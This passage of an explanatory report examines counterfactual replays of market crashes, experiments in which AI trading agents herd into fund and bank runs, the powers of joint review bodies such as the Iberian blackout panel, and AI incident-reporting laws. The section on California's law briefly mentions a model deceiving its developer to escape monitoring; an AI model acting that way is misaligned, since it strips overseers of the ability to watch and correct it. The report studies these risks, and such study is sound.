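A counterfactual replay starts with a model in which each simulated trader follows a rule, such as buying when a share is priced below its underlying value. The investigator calibrates the model by adjusting it until it resembles the real market on ordinary days, then adds the conditions of the day in question and checks that the model produces something like the real event. Once it does, the investigator removes or changes one factor, such as a large sale, and runs the model again.

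An investigator who tunes a model to the crash itself can nearly always reproduce it, so the match proves little. A match is stronger evidence if the model was first fitted to ordinary days.

Simulated traders usually act partly at random, so investigators run the simulation many times with the sale and many times without it, then compare how often the market crashes, as they do with reruns of an AI agent. They can get a clearer answer from fewer runs by using the same random numbers in both versions, so that each run with the sale can be compared with one that differs only in leaving it out.

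### When two models fit the same crash

The central weakness of the method is that several different models can reproduce the same price path. Suppose an outside sale pushes the price down by s percent, and each fall of 1% makes trading programs sell enough to cause a further fall of k percent, where k is less than 1. The total fall is

s + sk + sk² + … = s / (1 − k)

If the real price fell by 5%, a model with s = 4 and k = 0.2 fits exactly, and so does one with s = 1 and k = 0.8. Without the trading programs, the price would fall by 4% in the first model and by 1% in the second. The models therefore give different estimates of how much the programs mattered, and investigators can't tell from the price path which is right.

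The two models do agree on other questions. Both give a fall of 2.5% if the outside sale is half as large. An investigator can therefore trust some answers without knowing which model is correct. To settle the rest, the investigator has to check the models against more than the price, such as how much each group of traders sold after each fall.

### Inferring hidden sales from public prices

Investigators sometimes have only prices to work from. In the week of 6 August 2007, several of the most successful US hedge funds reported record losses, and one Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% of its value. The worst losses were at quantitative funds, which use computer models to choose some shares to buy and others to sell short, which means borrowing shares and selling them to profit if the price falls. Outsiders could not see the funds' accounts.

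Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, instead ran a simple trading strategy on public prices. It buys shares that have recently done worse than average and sells short those that have done better:

holding in a share = −(its return − average return) / number of shares

The holdings add up to zero, so the strategy neither gains nor loses if all shares move by the same percentage. It tends to profit when prices that have moved too far come back. If it suddenly loses money, recent losers are falling further and recent winners are still rising. This would happen if large funds with similar holdings were closing them all at once.

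Khandani and Lo suggested that at least one large fund had been forced to sell, possibly because a lender had demanded more collateral. The sales moved prices against funds with similar portfolios, and some of those funds then had to sell too. Borrowing amplifies such a cascade. If a fund holds $800 million of shares, bought with $700 million of borrowed money and $100 million of its own, a 2% fall in the shares reduces its own money to $84 million. To return to holding shares worth eight times its own money, it has to sell $112 million of them, about 14% of what it has left.

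The strategies recovered sharply on 10 August. This supports the explanation, because prices would probably not have rebounded if bad news about the companies had caused the losses.

Khandani and Lo's second paper titled *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2008) used about 805 million trades from July to September 2007. It found two bursts of selling, one from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August and a longer one from the opening of trading until 1 p.m. on 6 August. Portfolios of shares that looked cheap on standard accounting measures had declined steadily through July, so the selling had probably started well before the week of the record losses. A simulated market maker, which profited by trading with people who wanted to buy or sell immediately, lost money in that week but not before or after. Khandani and Lo inferred that real market makers began withdrawing money on 8 August,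 which made the remaining sales harder to absorb.

The simulated strategy had no effect on prices, so this was not a full counterfactual replay. It showed what a fund with such holdings would have lost, but not that any particular fund had sold. Khandani and Lo called their hypotheses "speculative, tentative, and based solely on indirect evidence". In 2007 they thought some people in the industry knew what had happened, but a year later they doubted that even those directly involved had a complete view of it.

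### Replaying the 2010 Flash Crash

A team mainly from Imperial College London built a much more detailed artificial market to replay the E-mini's collapse on 6 May 2010. Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues (2024), in *High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis*, advanced it in steps of 100 milliseconds and matched orders by the same rules as a real exchange. The market had five types of trader:

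| Type | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fundamental trader | Buys below the underlying value and sells above it |
| Long-term momentum trader | Follows a slowly changing price trend |
| Short-term momentum trader | Follows the latest price changes, as some high-frequency traders do |
| Noise trader | Stands for trading that neither value nor trend explains |
| Market maker | Offers to buy and sell until its holdings reach a limit, then trades to reduce them |

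Gao and colleagues calibrated their simulation by looking for settings that gave simulated prices the statistical features of real ones. Because each full simulation is slow, they used a machine-learning model, called a surrogate, to estimate how well a given group of settings would fit. They then added a seller that copied the mutual fund's program, and the simulated market crashed in much the same way as the real one.

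The crash was smaller when fundamental traders acted more often. The seller's target share of volume and the market makers' limit on their holdings also affected its size, but neither had a consistent effect. For example, raising the limit made the crash larger over part of the range and smaller over another part. One plausible reason is that a market maker with a higher limit absorbs more of the selling but has more to sell off once it reaches the limit. A regulator who tested only two limits could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about whether to raise or lower the limit.

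The team also studied much smaller crashes. Earlier researchers had counted more than 18,000 of them in US shares between 2006 and 2011. The market makers' limit affected how often these crashes happened and how large they were. How often fundamental traders acted had no obvious effect, perhaps because such crashes end before slower traders respond.

The replay can't show whether the mutual fund caused the real crash, because Gao and colleagues put its program into the model as the trigger. The model also has only one market, so it can't be used to test whether the crash worsened because arbitrageurs stopped linking futures to shares. Gao and colleagues also review several rival models from earlier work. In one, high-frequency traders produce crashes by widening the gap between buying and selling prices and by selling at the same time. In another, a large sale sets off a feedback loop among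 these traders. Gao and colleagues accept that the exact causes of flash crashes remain unclear.

The result on fundamental traders is the most convincing, because the market in Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin's simpler simulation also crashed less often when ordinary traders were more active. But both models assume that some fast traders chase falling prices, so they are not fully independent evidence.

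### The Bank of England's warning

The traders in these replays follow fixed rules. In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, considered what might happen if AI agents took their place. She warned that agents could make prices swing more in a crisis if they "respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers" (Breeden, 2026). They wouldn't have to respond identically, because fifty sellers with slightly different thresholds can still trigger one another's sales.

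Breeden was describing a future risk. She said trading firms so far mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly. One safeguard she raised was a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

The Bank of England had already told Parliament in April that it was testing whether herding by AI agents could amplify sell-offs, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). It is also a partner in *Project Logos* (2026), run by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The project will use a simulated market to compare rule-based fund managers with ones that use language models, and to look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. It was still under way in June, but other researchers have already run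 similar experiments.

### Trial and error in the ECB experiment

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper published by the European Central Bank (ECB), put two kinds of AI investor into the same game. A mutual fund has 50 investors with one share each. Thirty of them choose, without seeing one another's decisions, whether to redeem their share (sell it back to the fund) or stay. Redeeming pays 1. To pay those who leave, the fund has to sell assets at a loss, which leaves less for those who stay:

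payoff from staying = 2 × θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

Here W is the number who redeem, and θ (theta) is the strength of the economy on a scale from 0 to 1.

If nobody else redeems, staying is better than redeeming whenever θ is above 0.5. If the other 29 all redeem, staying pays about 1.31θ, which is better only when θ is above about 0.76 (the paper gives 0.77). Theory predicts that everyone redeems when θ is below 0.5 and everyone stays when it is above the upper threshold. Between the two, each investor does best by matching the rest, so the group might all redeem or all stay.

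Some of the investors were Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error. Each program keeps an estimate of what redeeming and staying pay at each level of θ, and updates it after every attempt:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest payoff

Each program usually makes the choice with the higher estimate but sometimes picks at random, less often as training goes on. The researchers trained 30 programs together for 500,000 episodes and repeated this 25 times. In separate runs, the investors were 30 copies of R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each copy read a description of the game and made one decision.

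In the basic game, the Q-learning investors all switched from redeeming to staying at a θ of about 0.56, which theory allows. In the middle range of θ, some language-model investors redeemed and others stayed, even though they had identical instructions and the researchers had turned the random-variation setting to zero.

The researchers then made θ the probability that the fund paid out. If it defaulted, investors who had stayed got nothing. The average payoff from staying was the same as before, so theory predicts the same choices. The language-model investors hardly changed their choices. The Q-learning investors now kept redeeming until θ reached about 0.85, although staying was better above 0.77 whatever the others did.

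### The hot stove effect

This result follows from the "hot stove effect". *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the experiment, traces the name to Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

Suppose θ is 0.8 and everyone stays. Staying pays 2 four times in five and nothing otherwise, or 1.6 on average. If a program's estimate is 1.6, five defaults in a row will reduce it to about 0.94, less than the certain 1 from redeeming. The chance that any five consecutive attempts all end in default is 1 in 3,125, but over many thousands of attempts it will almost certainly happen. The program then starts to redeem, so it stops gathering evidence about staying and is slow to correct the mistake. A default also affects every investor who stayed, so many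 programs become too cautious at the same time. Each one that redeems lowers the payoff for those that stay.

The researchers tested this explanation by letting investors recover 0.75 after a default and reducing the payoff in good times to keep the average the same. The level of θ at which the programs switched to staying fell by about 0.2. Giving less weight to the latest payoff delayed the drift towards redeeming. The hot stove effect predicts both results.

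The language-model result is evidence that copies of one model need not act identically. But the copies all made the same choice when one option was clearly better, and in a severe crisis selling might look clearly better to all of them. They also reasoned more alike when each received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. All 30 then wrote that they expected the others to redeem below some cut-off, though their written reasoning may not reflect what determined their choices. At a θ of 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed because their estimates differed.

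### When agents can react to a run

The language-model investors in the ECB game chose only once, so they could not react to a run that had already started. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) gave 15 simulated depositors 12 rounds to leave their money in a bank or withdraw it. After each round, the depositors learned how the withdrawals had affected the bank. Seven language models each played five times, with all the depositors in a game using the same model. The bank failed in 77% of the games, although it would have survived if the depositors had stayed. A similar game, in which lenders could renew a loan or demand repayment, ended in failure 83% of the time.

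Part of this fragility comes from the design. The researchers chose conditions in which failure was a real possibility. Each agent reported a probability of withdrawing, and the software used that probability to decide at random whether it withdrew. If each of 15 depositors reports only a 5% probability, there is a 54% chance that at least one withdraws in that round, and the others then see a weaker bank. The experiment shows that language-model agents can turn early withdrawals into a run, but the 77% figure is not an estimate for real banks.

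The failure rate fell sharply, to 26%, when the depositors could form a coalition whose members promised to stay. The drop came mainly in games where many joined early.

Similar behaviour can also steady a market. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models to trade in 64 situations. They removed the part of each response that moved the price towards the asset's true value, and found that the rest was more alike between more capable models. Coming from the same company made no significant difference to how alike two models were.

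The researchers then let language models trade in a simulated market where they could see the asset's value. The more of the trading the models did, the more closely the price followed that value. But when every agent read the same false commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high, more AI trading made the price less accurate. With only AI traders, the average error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the commentary was neutral.

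### A model of automated wealth management

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a market in which AI agents manage ordinary investors' savings. Each agent forms a view of 20 large US companies, chooses a mix of shares, checks the risk and trades. The agents are formulas, not language models, and Kohli based the similarity of their views partly on Ross and colleagues' measurements. Separate risk rules can override those views. Half of the agents sell when prices become more volatile, and 30% halve their shareholdings after a 15% loss.

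Kohli measures synchronised selling using only the movement in the share index that the agents' own trades cause. He calculates this movement over every five-day period and finds the fall that only the worst 1% of periods exceed. This fall was 1.41% when agents managed 5% of the market and 2.16% when they managed 15%.

To test the effect of relying on few AI models, Kohli calculated how many independent investors would show as much agreement as the agents:

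effective number = 1 / [(1 − h) × (c + (1 − c) × H)]

H is the probability that two clients chosen at random use the same provider, c is the share of a model's view that is common to all providers, and h is the share of an agent's view that depends on its own client. With h = 0.4, c = 0.48 and an H of 0.66, which matches the consumer chatbot market in September 2026, the answer is about 2, however many millions of clients there are. Even if no two clients used the same provider, it would rise only to about 3.5.

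Yet greater concentration did not make falls in the index larger. An agent that comes to prefer one share usually sells another to buy it, so the effects on the index largely cancel. The risk rules, by contrast, trigger sales of everything at once. In 240 simulated markets with varied settings, provider concentration did not help predict how severe the agents' selling would be.

Kohli concludes that shared models instead crowd investors into the same individual shares. The simulations support this only weakly, since spreading clients more evenly across providers reduced the largest swings of shares relative to one another by only 1 to 5%. Concentration clearly mattered when one provider's model was faulty. A false signal to a provider with 80% of clients pushed the index down by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% for a provider with 10%.

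Kohli also replayed past crises using real share prices, with agents managing 10% of the market:

| Episode | Fall without agents | Extra fall with agents, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 hedge-fund crisis | 25.3% | 2.5 |
| 2000–01 dot-com crash | 26.3% | 1.1 |
| 2008 financial crisis | 67.8% | −1.5 |
| 2011 euro crisis | 18.8% | 1.8 |
| 2018 volatility shocks | 23.2% | 0.9 |
| 2020 pandemic crash | 39.7% | 8.6 |
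| 2022 bear market | 17.8% | −0.2 |

The agents made the fast crash of 2020 much deeper. In the long decline of 2008, they sold early and bought again before the market reached its lowest point, so the final fall was slightly smaller.

The replay's exact figures may be inaccurate because real prices from 2020 already reflect sales by funds with similar risk rules, and the replay adds the agents' sales on top. It also has no bargain hunters who might have bought more as the agents pushed prices down. The contrast between fast and slow crashes is more believable because it follows from how quickly the rules respond.

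Giving agents different risk-rule settings reduced the measure of synchronised selling by 52%, for the same reason that setting relays to different thresholds would have helped in Spain. Spreading trades over five days reduced the measure by 24%. Moving clients to a wider range of AI providers made no detectable difference.

### Why the results differ

These experiments gave the agents different decisions to make and different information:

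| Experiment | Decision | What agents learn about others' actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anand and colleagues, Q-learning | Leave a fund or stay | Their effect on payoffs, over many episodes | Agents leave together too often |
| Anand and colleagues, language model | Leave a fund or stay | Nothing | Agents split when either choice is reasonable |
| Fu and colleagues | Withdraw from a bank or stay | The bank's condition after each round | Most banks fail |
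| Ross and colleagues | Buy or sell one asset | The price after each round | Prices improve unless agents share false information |
| Kohli | Choose among shares, with fixed rules for cutting risk | Prices and volatility | The risk rules cause the index-wide selling |

The disagreement over shared models depends mostly on whether a fixed rule or a language model determines when agents leave the market. In Kohli's model, the AI provider affects an agent's opinion of each share, but a fixed rule determines when the agent sells everything, so a shared AI model can do little to cause a general sell-off. Sharing a model could matter much more if real agents also used it to decide when to sell everything. Fu and colleagues' depositors did use a language model to decide when to withdraw, but the experiment never mixed different models in one bank, so it can't show whether variety would have helped.

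The contrast between Q-learning and language models also depends on their experience with defaults. The Q-learning programs had been through thousands of defaults, while DeepSeek's model had only read that a default was possible. If a firm trained a language model further on the firm's own trading losses, the model might learn to avoid risk as the Q-learning programs did. Anand and colleagues suggest studying such hybrids.

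### Records that would decide between them

Suppose 10,000 accounts run by AI agents sell heavily on the same afternoon. If risk rules caused the selling, accounts with the same volatility threshold should have sold at about the same time, whichever AI model they used. If a shared model caused it, accounts on that model should have sold together even when their thresholds differed. Investigators would need each account's model version and risk settings, and when each rule took effect.

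If false information caused the sell-off, agents that had read a particular story should have sold while similar agents that had not read it held on. If it was a run, the later sellers should sell less often when investigators rerun them without the earlier sales. To test for the hot stove effect, investigators would need the training history, so that they could retrain a copy of the program with fewer or milder losses and check whether it still sold as readily.

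Regulators don't yet have systematic records of the types of AI that market participants use or how firms train them. Anand and colleagues call for regulators to collect this data.

Kohli proposes a less intrusive measurement that could at least detect synchronised trading. Each platform would put its clients' trades on a common scale, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and report only the total. If N accounts have an average correlation of r, the expected square of the combined total is

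N + N(N − 1)r

If each account's trades have a variance of 1, the variance of their total is 10,000 for 10,000 independent accounts, but about 30 million if the correlation between accounts is 0.3. Platforms could add random noise to protect their clients' privacy, and a difference this large would still be visible. A regulator could then see that the accounts were trading alike, but would still need the records behind individual trades to find out why.

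## Who conducts joint reviews and what powers they have

If AI agents caused a sell-off, many trading firms, platforms and model developers would each hold some of the records, and they would normally have no duty to share them with one another. Most coordinated failures raise the same problem. In a joint review, several authorities or organisations pool data and publish shared findings, but their legal powers largely determine how much data they can pool.

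### Four review bodies compared

CFTC and SEC staff jointly reviewed the 2010 Flash Crash. In Europe, an expert panel investigates each major grid failure, as one did after the Iberian blackout. FERC and NERC run joint inquiries into large power failures in North America. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government launched in 2022, reviewed major cyberattacks until the government dismissed its members in January 2025.

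| | CFTC-SEC review | European panel (Iberia) | FERC-NERC inquiries | Cyber Safety Review Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who convenes it | The two agencies | ENTSO-E, under EU rules | FERC and NERC | Department of Homeland Security |
| Who sits on it | The agencies' staff | Grid operators, coordination centres and regulators | Staff of FERC, NERC and its regional bodies | Officials and industry experts |
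| Can it compel records? | Yes, from firms the agencies supervise | Grid operators must report, but plant owners could refuse | Yes, from power companies | No |
| Does it assign blame? | It describes conduct, and the agencies prosecute separately | No | No, but FERC can penalise companies later | It criticises companies by name but can't punish them |
| How long does it take? | 12 days for a preliminary report, under five months for the final one | Five months for the facts, eleven for the causes | About six to eleven months | About five to eight months from the start of a review |
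| Must anyone act on the findings? | No, but the agencies can make rules | No | No, but FERC can order binding standards | No |

The 2010 review was quick partly because the SEC and CFTC already supervised most of the firms involved. They could inspect those firms' books and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over evidence. In *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*, Schapiro and Gensler (2010) credited staff at both agencies with searching the data and interviewing market participants. An advisory committee of outside experts made recommendations in February 2011, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The agencies' independence was limited, however, because they were examining a failure in markets whose rules they had approved.

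FERC can also issue subpoenas, and US power companies have to answer NERC's requests for data. These powers apply only within each body's jurisdiction. The data centres that disconnected from the grid in Northern Virginia in 2024 were not subject to NERC's standards, so NERC's staff had to learn about their backup systems by talking to the owners.

The Cyber Safety Review Board could not compel anyone to cooperate, yet it published some of the bluntest findings of the four. In April 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese group's intrusion into its email service, and that the company's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had cooperated with the review, and another company might read the report and decide to hand over less information. The board also drew members from the industry it reviewed, and its deputy chair, a Google executive, stood aside from the Microsoft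 case.

The department dismissed the board's members on 20 January 2025, along with those of its other advisory committees. The board was partway through reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into US telephone companies. In June 2025 a group of senators were still urging the department to restore the board. The board was created by executive order, so the department can leave it empty or appoint new members without a change in the law.

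### When nobody has to act

Two FERC-NERC inquiries show why it matters whether recommendations are binding. In February 2011, cold weather froze power plants in Texas and the Southwest. The joint inquiry recommended that owners protect their equipment, but owners did not have to comply. In February 2021, a worse storm froze many more plants in Texas, and a second inquiry found some of the same weaknesses. NERC's first mandatory cold-weather standards took effect in April 2023.

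FERC can also impose penalties. After a blackout in Arizona and Southern California in September 2011, it published a joint report with NERC on the causes. Its enforcement staff then negotiated settlements with several of the organisations involved. One settlement included a $12 million penalty for a Californian irrigation district that ran part of the grid.

The European panel has neither power. It made 22 recommendations on the Iberian blackout, including mandatory voltage control for new generating equipment. Red Eléctrica (2026) answered that many were already in place or under way in Spain and promised to study whether the rest were practical.

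### Who sat on the Iberian panel

EU rules require the leaders of such a panel to come from grid operators that the failure did not affect. The Iberian panel's two leaders came from the Austrian and Hungarian operators. Of its 49 members, 30 came from regulators and 19 from grid operators and regional coordination centres, the bodies that help neighbouring operators plan together. It met 16 times between May 2025 and March 2026. The coordination centres also ran their own investigation. According to TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout*, the panel included that investigation's conclusions in the final report.

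ENTSO-E lists the members by name. Red Eléctrica, which ran the Spanish grid, had one seat. Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, had three. Neither the companies that owned the disconnected power plants nor the distribution companies had a seat.

Those companies objected early. AELEC, the association of Spain's largest electricity companies, asked for seats for generators and distributors, according to Strategic Energy. The head of the European lobby group Eurelectric complained that the panel had excluded distributors' associations (Rinaldi, 2025, *Data access on Spanish blackout is lacking, electricity lobby group finds*).

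The complaint has some merit. Plant owners know their own protection relays better than anyone else, and NERC had benefited from having inverter manufacturers on its task force after the Blue Cut Fire. Red Eléctrica, a party to the dispute, could also comment on drafts as a panel member, while its opponents could not. But it had only one of the panel's 49 members, and it said that panel members from outside the company had produced the simulations it later cited in its defence.

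The regulators, who supplied most of the panel, had a less obvious conflict of interest. EPRI argues that operators, their associations, regulators and energy ministries shouldn't usually be the main or only investigators of a blackout, because each may have its own decisions to defend. It prefers a committee drawn from several parties. The Iberian panel partly meets that standard, since grid operators have a reason to blame the rules and power plants, while regulators have a reason to defend the rules, so each group could check the other. The panel's root-cause tree includes Red Eléctrica's manual switching, the narrow voltage margin in Spain's rules and the poor performance of some plants, which suggests that no single group controlled the result.

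### The dispute over Iberian data

The panel could require data from the grid operators but had to get most of the plants' records through Red Eléctrica. Within a month, collection of those records had stalled. ENTSO-E's *Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2025), a letter to Spain's energy minister, Sara Aagesen, reported that generators and distributors were reluctant to share data, citing legal duties of confidentiality. ENTSO-E promised to keep the data strictly confidential and use it only for the investigation, and offered to take it from Red Eléctrica, the government's own inquiry or directly from the owners.

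The ministry gave the companies until 10 June. AELEC called it "absolutely false" that the companies were hiding information or delaying their answers, according to Ara's *The power outage leads to a battle over transparency*. Eurelectric instead accused Red Eléctrica and ENTSO-E of withholding data.

By mid-July, ENTSO-E (2025) could confirm that all parties had provided data, but the panel was still checking whether the data were complete, and they turned out not to be. Ebre Digital reported that when the investigators presented the factual report in October, they said 33 generating companies and the distributors had agreed to let Red Eléctrica pass on their data, but eight other companies had not. Lusa's *Experts emphasise lack of data, no blame attributed in blackout report* (2025) says the panel had needed about 150 formal requests over five months and could reconstruct the event accurately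 only in August. Grid operators in Portugal and France had delivered their countries' data on time.

A power to compel disclosure would have closed only some of the gaps. It would have dealt with the eight refusals, but it could not have produced the fault recordings that some owners said they didn't have, or the output of rooftop panels that nobody had measured. Closing the other gaps would require a duty to record, imposed before the event. EPRI recommends binding standards for this that specify what starts a recording, how detailed it must be and how long the owner must keep it. It would also give investigators continuing access, because their analysis often shows that they need records nobody thought to request at the start.

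The Spanish government's committee had even less power over companies than the panel did. It collected information voluntarily and promised confidentiality. On 4 June 2025 it asked 67 organisations for permission to publish what they had supplied. One agreed, six refused, three wanted to approve the text first and 57 gave no express permission. The government therefore published details of individual plants only where it considered them essential to explain the blackout.

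### Rival reports and the interests behind them

Several organisations published their own accounts before the panel finished. The government's committee, which Aagesen chaired, reported after seven weeks, and Red Eléctrica reported a day later. AELEC's consultants followed within days, and EPRI published its review, funded by Iberdrola and Endesa, in 2026.

| Report | Interest of the author or funder | Main emphasis | Point against that interest |
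|---|---|---|---|
| Government committee | Sets energy policy, and the state owns 20% of Red Eléctrica's parent company | Too little voltage control available, through faults of both the operator and the plants | Criticises a company that the state partly owns |
| Red Eléctrica | Ran the grid | Plants that controlled voltage poorly or disconnected wrongly | Accepts that its measures against the power swings raised the voltage |
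| EPRI | Two utilities that own power plants paid for the work | Weak voltage control across the grid, and the operator's many manual actions | Notes that some large generators lacked equipment to damp power swings |

Each report's emphasis suits its source. Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) defends the company's planning by arguing that it was entitled to assume power plants would obey the rules. AELEC's consultants concluded that the main cause was a shortage of conventional plants able to control the voltage, especially in the south, and that Red Eléctrica made matters worse by reconnecting lines. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning and was unsure whether enough conventional plants had been running. It also asked why Red Eléctrica had not started hydroelectric plants, which can respond faster than gas plants.

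A claim can be correct even if the party making it has a stake in the findings. According to the record of the Congreso de los Diputados, AELEC's representative told parliament in June 2026 that disconnections of plants and customers had increased by a factor of 4.5 between 2021 and 2023. The figure helps the utilities because it points to how the grid was run. But others can check it, and the panel had also treated the overvoltage disconnections of 22 April, six days before the blackout, as relevant.

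The reports on the blackout agree on more than the public argument suggested. *Three perspectives on the blackout* (Giorgi, 2025) compared the government's report with those of Red Eléctrica and AELEC and found broad agreement on the technical facts. All three recorded many episodes of high voltage in the days before the blackout. They disagreed about the decisions of Red Eléctrica, the grid operator. For example, Red Eléctrica considered it necessary to hold the direct-current link to France at constant power. The government's committee thought this might have made things worse, and noted that the operator had not switched the link back, as it had on earlier occasions.

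They also largely agree on the remedy. Red Eléctrica, EPRI and the panel all recommended faster, more automatic voltage control, and Red Eléctrica and the panel also wanted a review of protection settings. Engineers could therefore begin these changes before anyone had settled who was at fault.

The authorities that wrote the rules also had an interest, though it attracted less comment. Aagesen told the Senate in March 2026 that under the existing rules "the blackout should not have happened". The regulator's report that month, according to a press release by the CNMC (2026), likewise found that the system had the legal and regulatory tools to secure supply. If that is right, whoever failed to use those tools is at fault. But the panel concluded that the regulatory framework needed to adapt. Its evidence supports that conclusion, because renewable plants that followed the rules still made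 the voltage less stable.

### Separating learning from liability

The panel declined to assign blame. Damian Cortinas, the chair of ENTSO-E's board, said "We are not a judicial body" and left that task to the Spanish authorities, according to ECO News' *The Iberian blackout was the worst in Europe* (2025).

The usual argument for this division is that people are more candid when their evidence can't be used against them. EPRI adds that a search for culprits tends to stop too soon. An investigator who finds that an operator made a mistake may not ask whether the procedures were unclear or the training poor, and the next operator will make the same mistake. Aviation has taken this division furthest. International rules make prevention the sole purpose of an accident investigation, and US law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's reports in lawsuits for damages.

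Causing a blackout is also different from breaking a rule. A company can contribute to a blackout while following the rules, as the renewable plants did, and a plant can break a rule without affecting the outcome. Red Eléctrica blurred this distinction when it announced that the final report had cleared it. The panel had said in its ENTSO-E briefing that it did not intend to allocate responsibility to anyone, so its silence about a breach doesn't show that there was none. In April 2026 the CNMC opened a case against Red Eléctrica over how it had scheduled power plants for the day of the blackout. The company says the panel did not list this scheduling among the causes, which could be true even if the scheduling broke the rules.

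Critics of no-blame reviews argue that somebody has to pay for the damage, and that customers can't claim compensation without knowing who was responsible. Eleven months after the blackout, Spain in English's *Spain's energy minister urges power firms to make last year's blackout information* (2026) reported that no inquiry had assigned responsibility and that much of the companies' information was anonymous. Anonymity also prevents outsiders from checking the analysis. By then Aagesen, the energy minister, was asking the companies to publish their data.

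The Iberian panel promised confidentiality and no blame, but eight companies still refused consent. They may have had good reason to be wary, because investigation was not fully separate from enforcement. The CNMC, which can fine electricity companies, had three experts on the panel, and two of its senior officials attended the government's working group as guests. The government's committee could also pass facts to the authorities that impose penalties, subject to the right against self-incrimination. El Español's *La CNMC prepara expedientes sancionadores para los posibles responsables del 'gran apagón'* (2026) reported, from unnamed sources, that the regulator would base its cases on the earlier official reports, with fines of up to €60 million.

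The regulator kept its two tasks formally separate. It told parliament that its recommendations were advisory and that it would deal with breaches in separate proceedings (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026). On 17 April 2026 it opened the case against Red Eléctrica for a suspected "very serious" infringement, and 19 cases against generating plants for suspected "serious" ones (Libertad Digital, *La CNMC abre expediente a Red Electrica por infracción "muy grave"*, 2026). A week later it opened 15 more, which concerned other days or periods, according to Ara's *Competition opens new files for infractions similar to those of the blackout* (2026). Both times, the CNMC (2026) stressed that the suspected breaches did not by themselves mean those companies had caused the blackout.

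These cases can take up to 18 months, so some may not end until 30 months after the blackout. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that the regulator had calculated the first fines, for minor infringements, by early December 2026. If investigators had held back the technical findings until the legal ones were ready, grid operators would have gone at least another winter without them.

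On balance, the evidence favours separate inquiries with different rules for different kinds of evidence. Both the investigators and the regulator should be able to demand a relay's recording, because it exists whether or not its owner is candid. An engineer can decline to explain why she chose a setting, so a promise that nobody will use her explanation to punish her matters most for this kind of evidence. She can rely on that promise only if the law backs it.

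### Laws on reporting AI incidents

AI has no equivalent of these review bodies, but several laws now require companies to report incidents:

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
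| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Suppliers of AI for listed uses, such as running critical infrastructure | Serious incidents | 15 days, or less for deaths and infrastructure failures | Tied to high-risk rules that the European Commission proposed to postpone |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
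| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Safety incidents | 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| US order on automated vehicles | Named manufacturers and operators | Crashes | Depends on severity | In force since 2021 |

The EU's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets specific reporting deadlines, from two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for other serious harm.

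California's definition is narrower. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by loss of control over a model or by theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). It also covers cases outside testing where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring and this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which is to publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027.

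These thresholds suit a single severe event better than a coordinated failure, in which the harm may be spread thinly over many systems. The US vehicle order, for example, pools crash reports that many companies are legally required to file, but a driverless taxi that stops in an intersection without hitting anything doesn't count as a crash. The order would therefore have missed nearly all of the 1,593 stops in San Francisco, which became known because California's utilities regulator asked Waymo about them.

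The laws also rely on each company to recognise its own incident. Under the EU's high-risk rules, a supplier must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the harm, and normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. If fifty suppliers each conclude that their system worked as designed, the incident may go unreported.

Voluntary schemes partly fill the gap. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor collect public reports, mostly from the press. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs a scheme for companies to share incidents anonymously. In 2025 the leading US developers agreed to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. None of these schemes has the power to make companies hand over logs. OpenAI likewise discloses information about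 its agents under its own framework.

### Could anyone pool several developers' records?

In the earlier example, purchasing agents at 12 companies, running on models from four developers, all order far too much copper on the same morning. The evidence would be spread across the developers, the companies and the supplier whose price list the agents read.

The European Commission comes closest to having the necessary powers. It can require a developer of a general-purpose model to supply documents, further information and access to the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could send requests to all four developers in the same week. But the Act provides these powers to check whether each developer complies with the law and to assess systemic risks. It doesn't set up an inquiry into the cause of a shared failure, with a duty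 to publish findings from the combined records.
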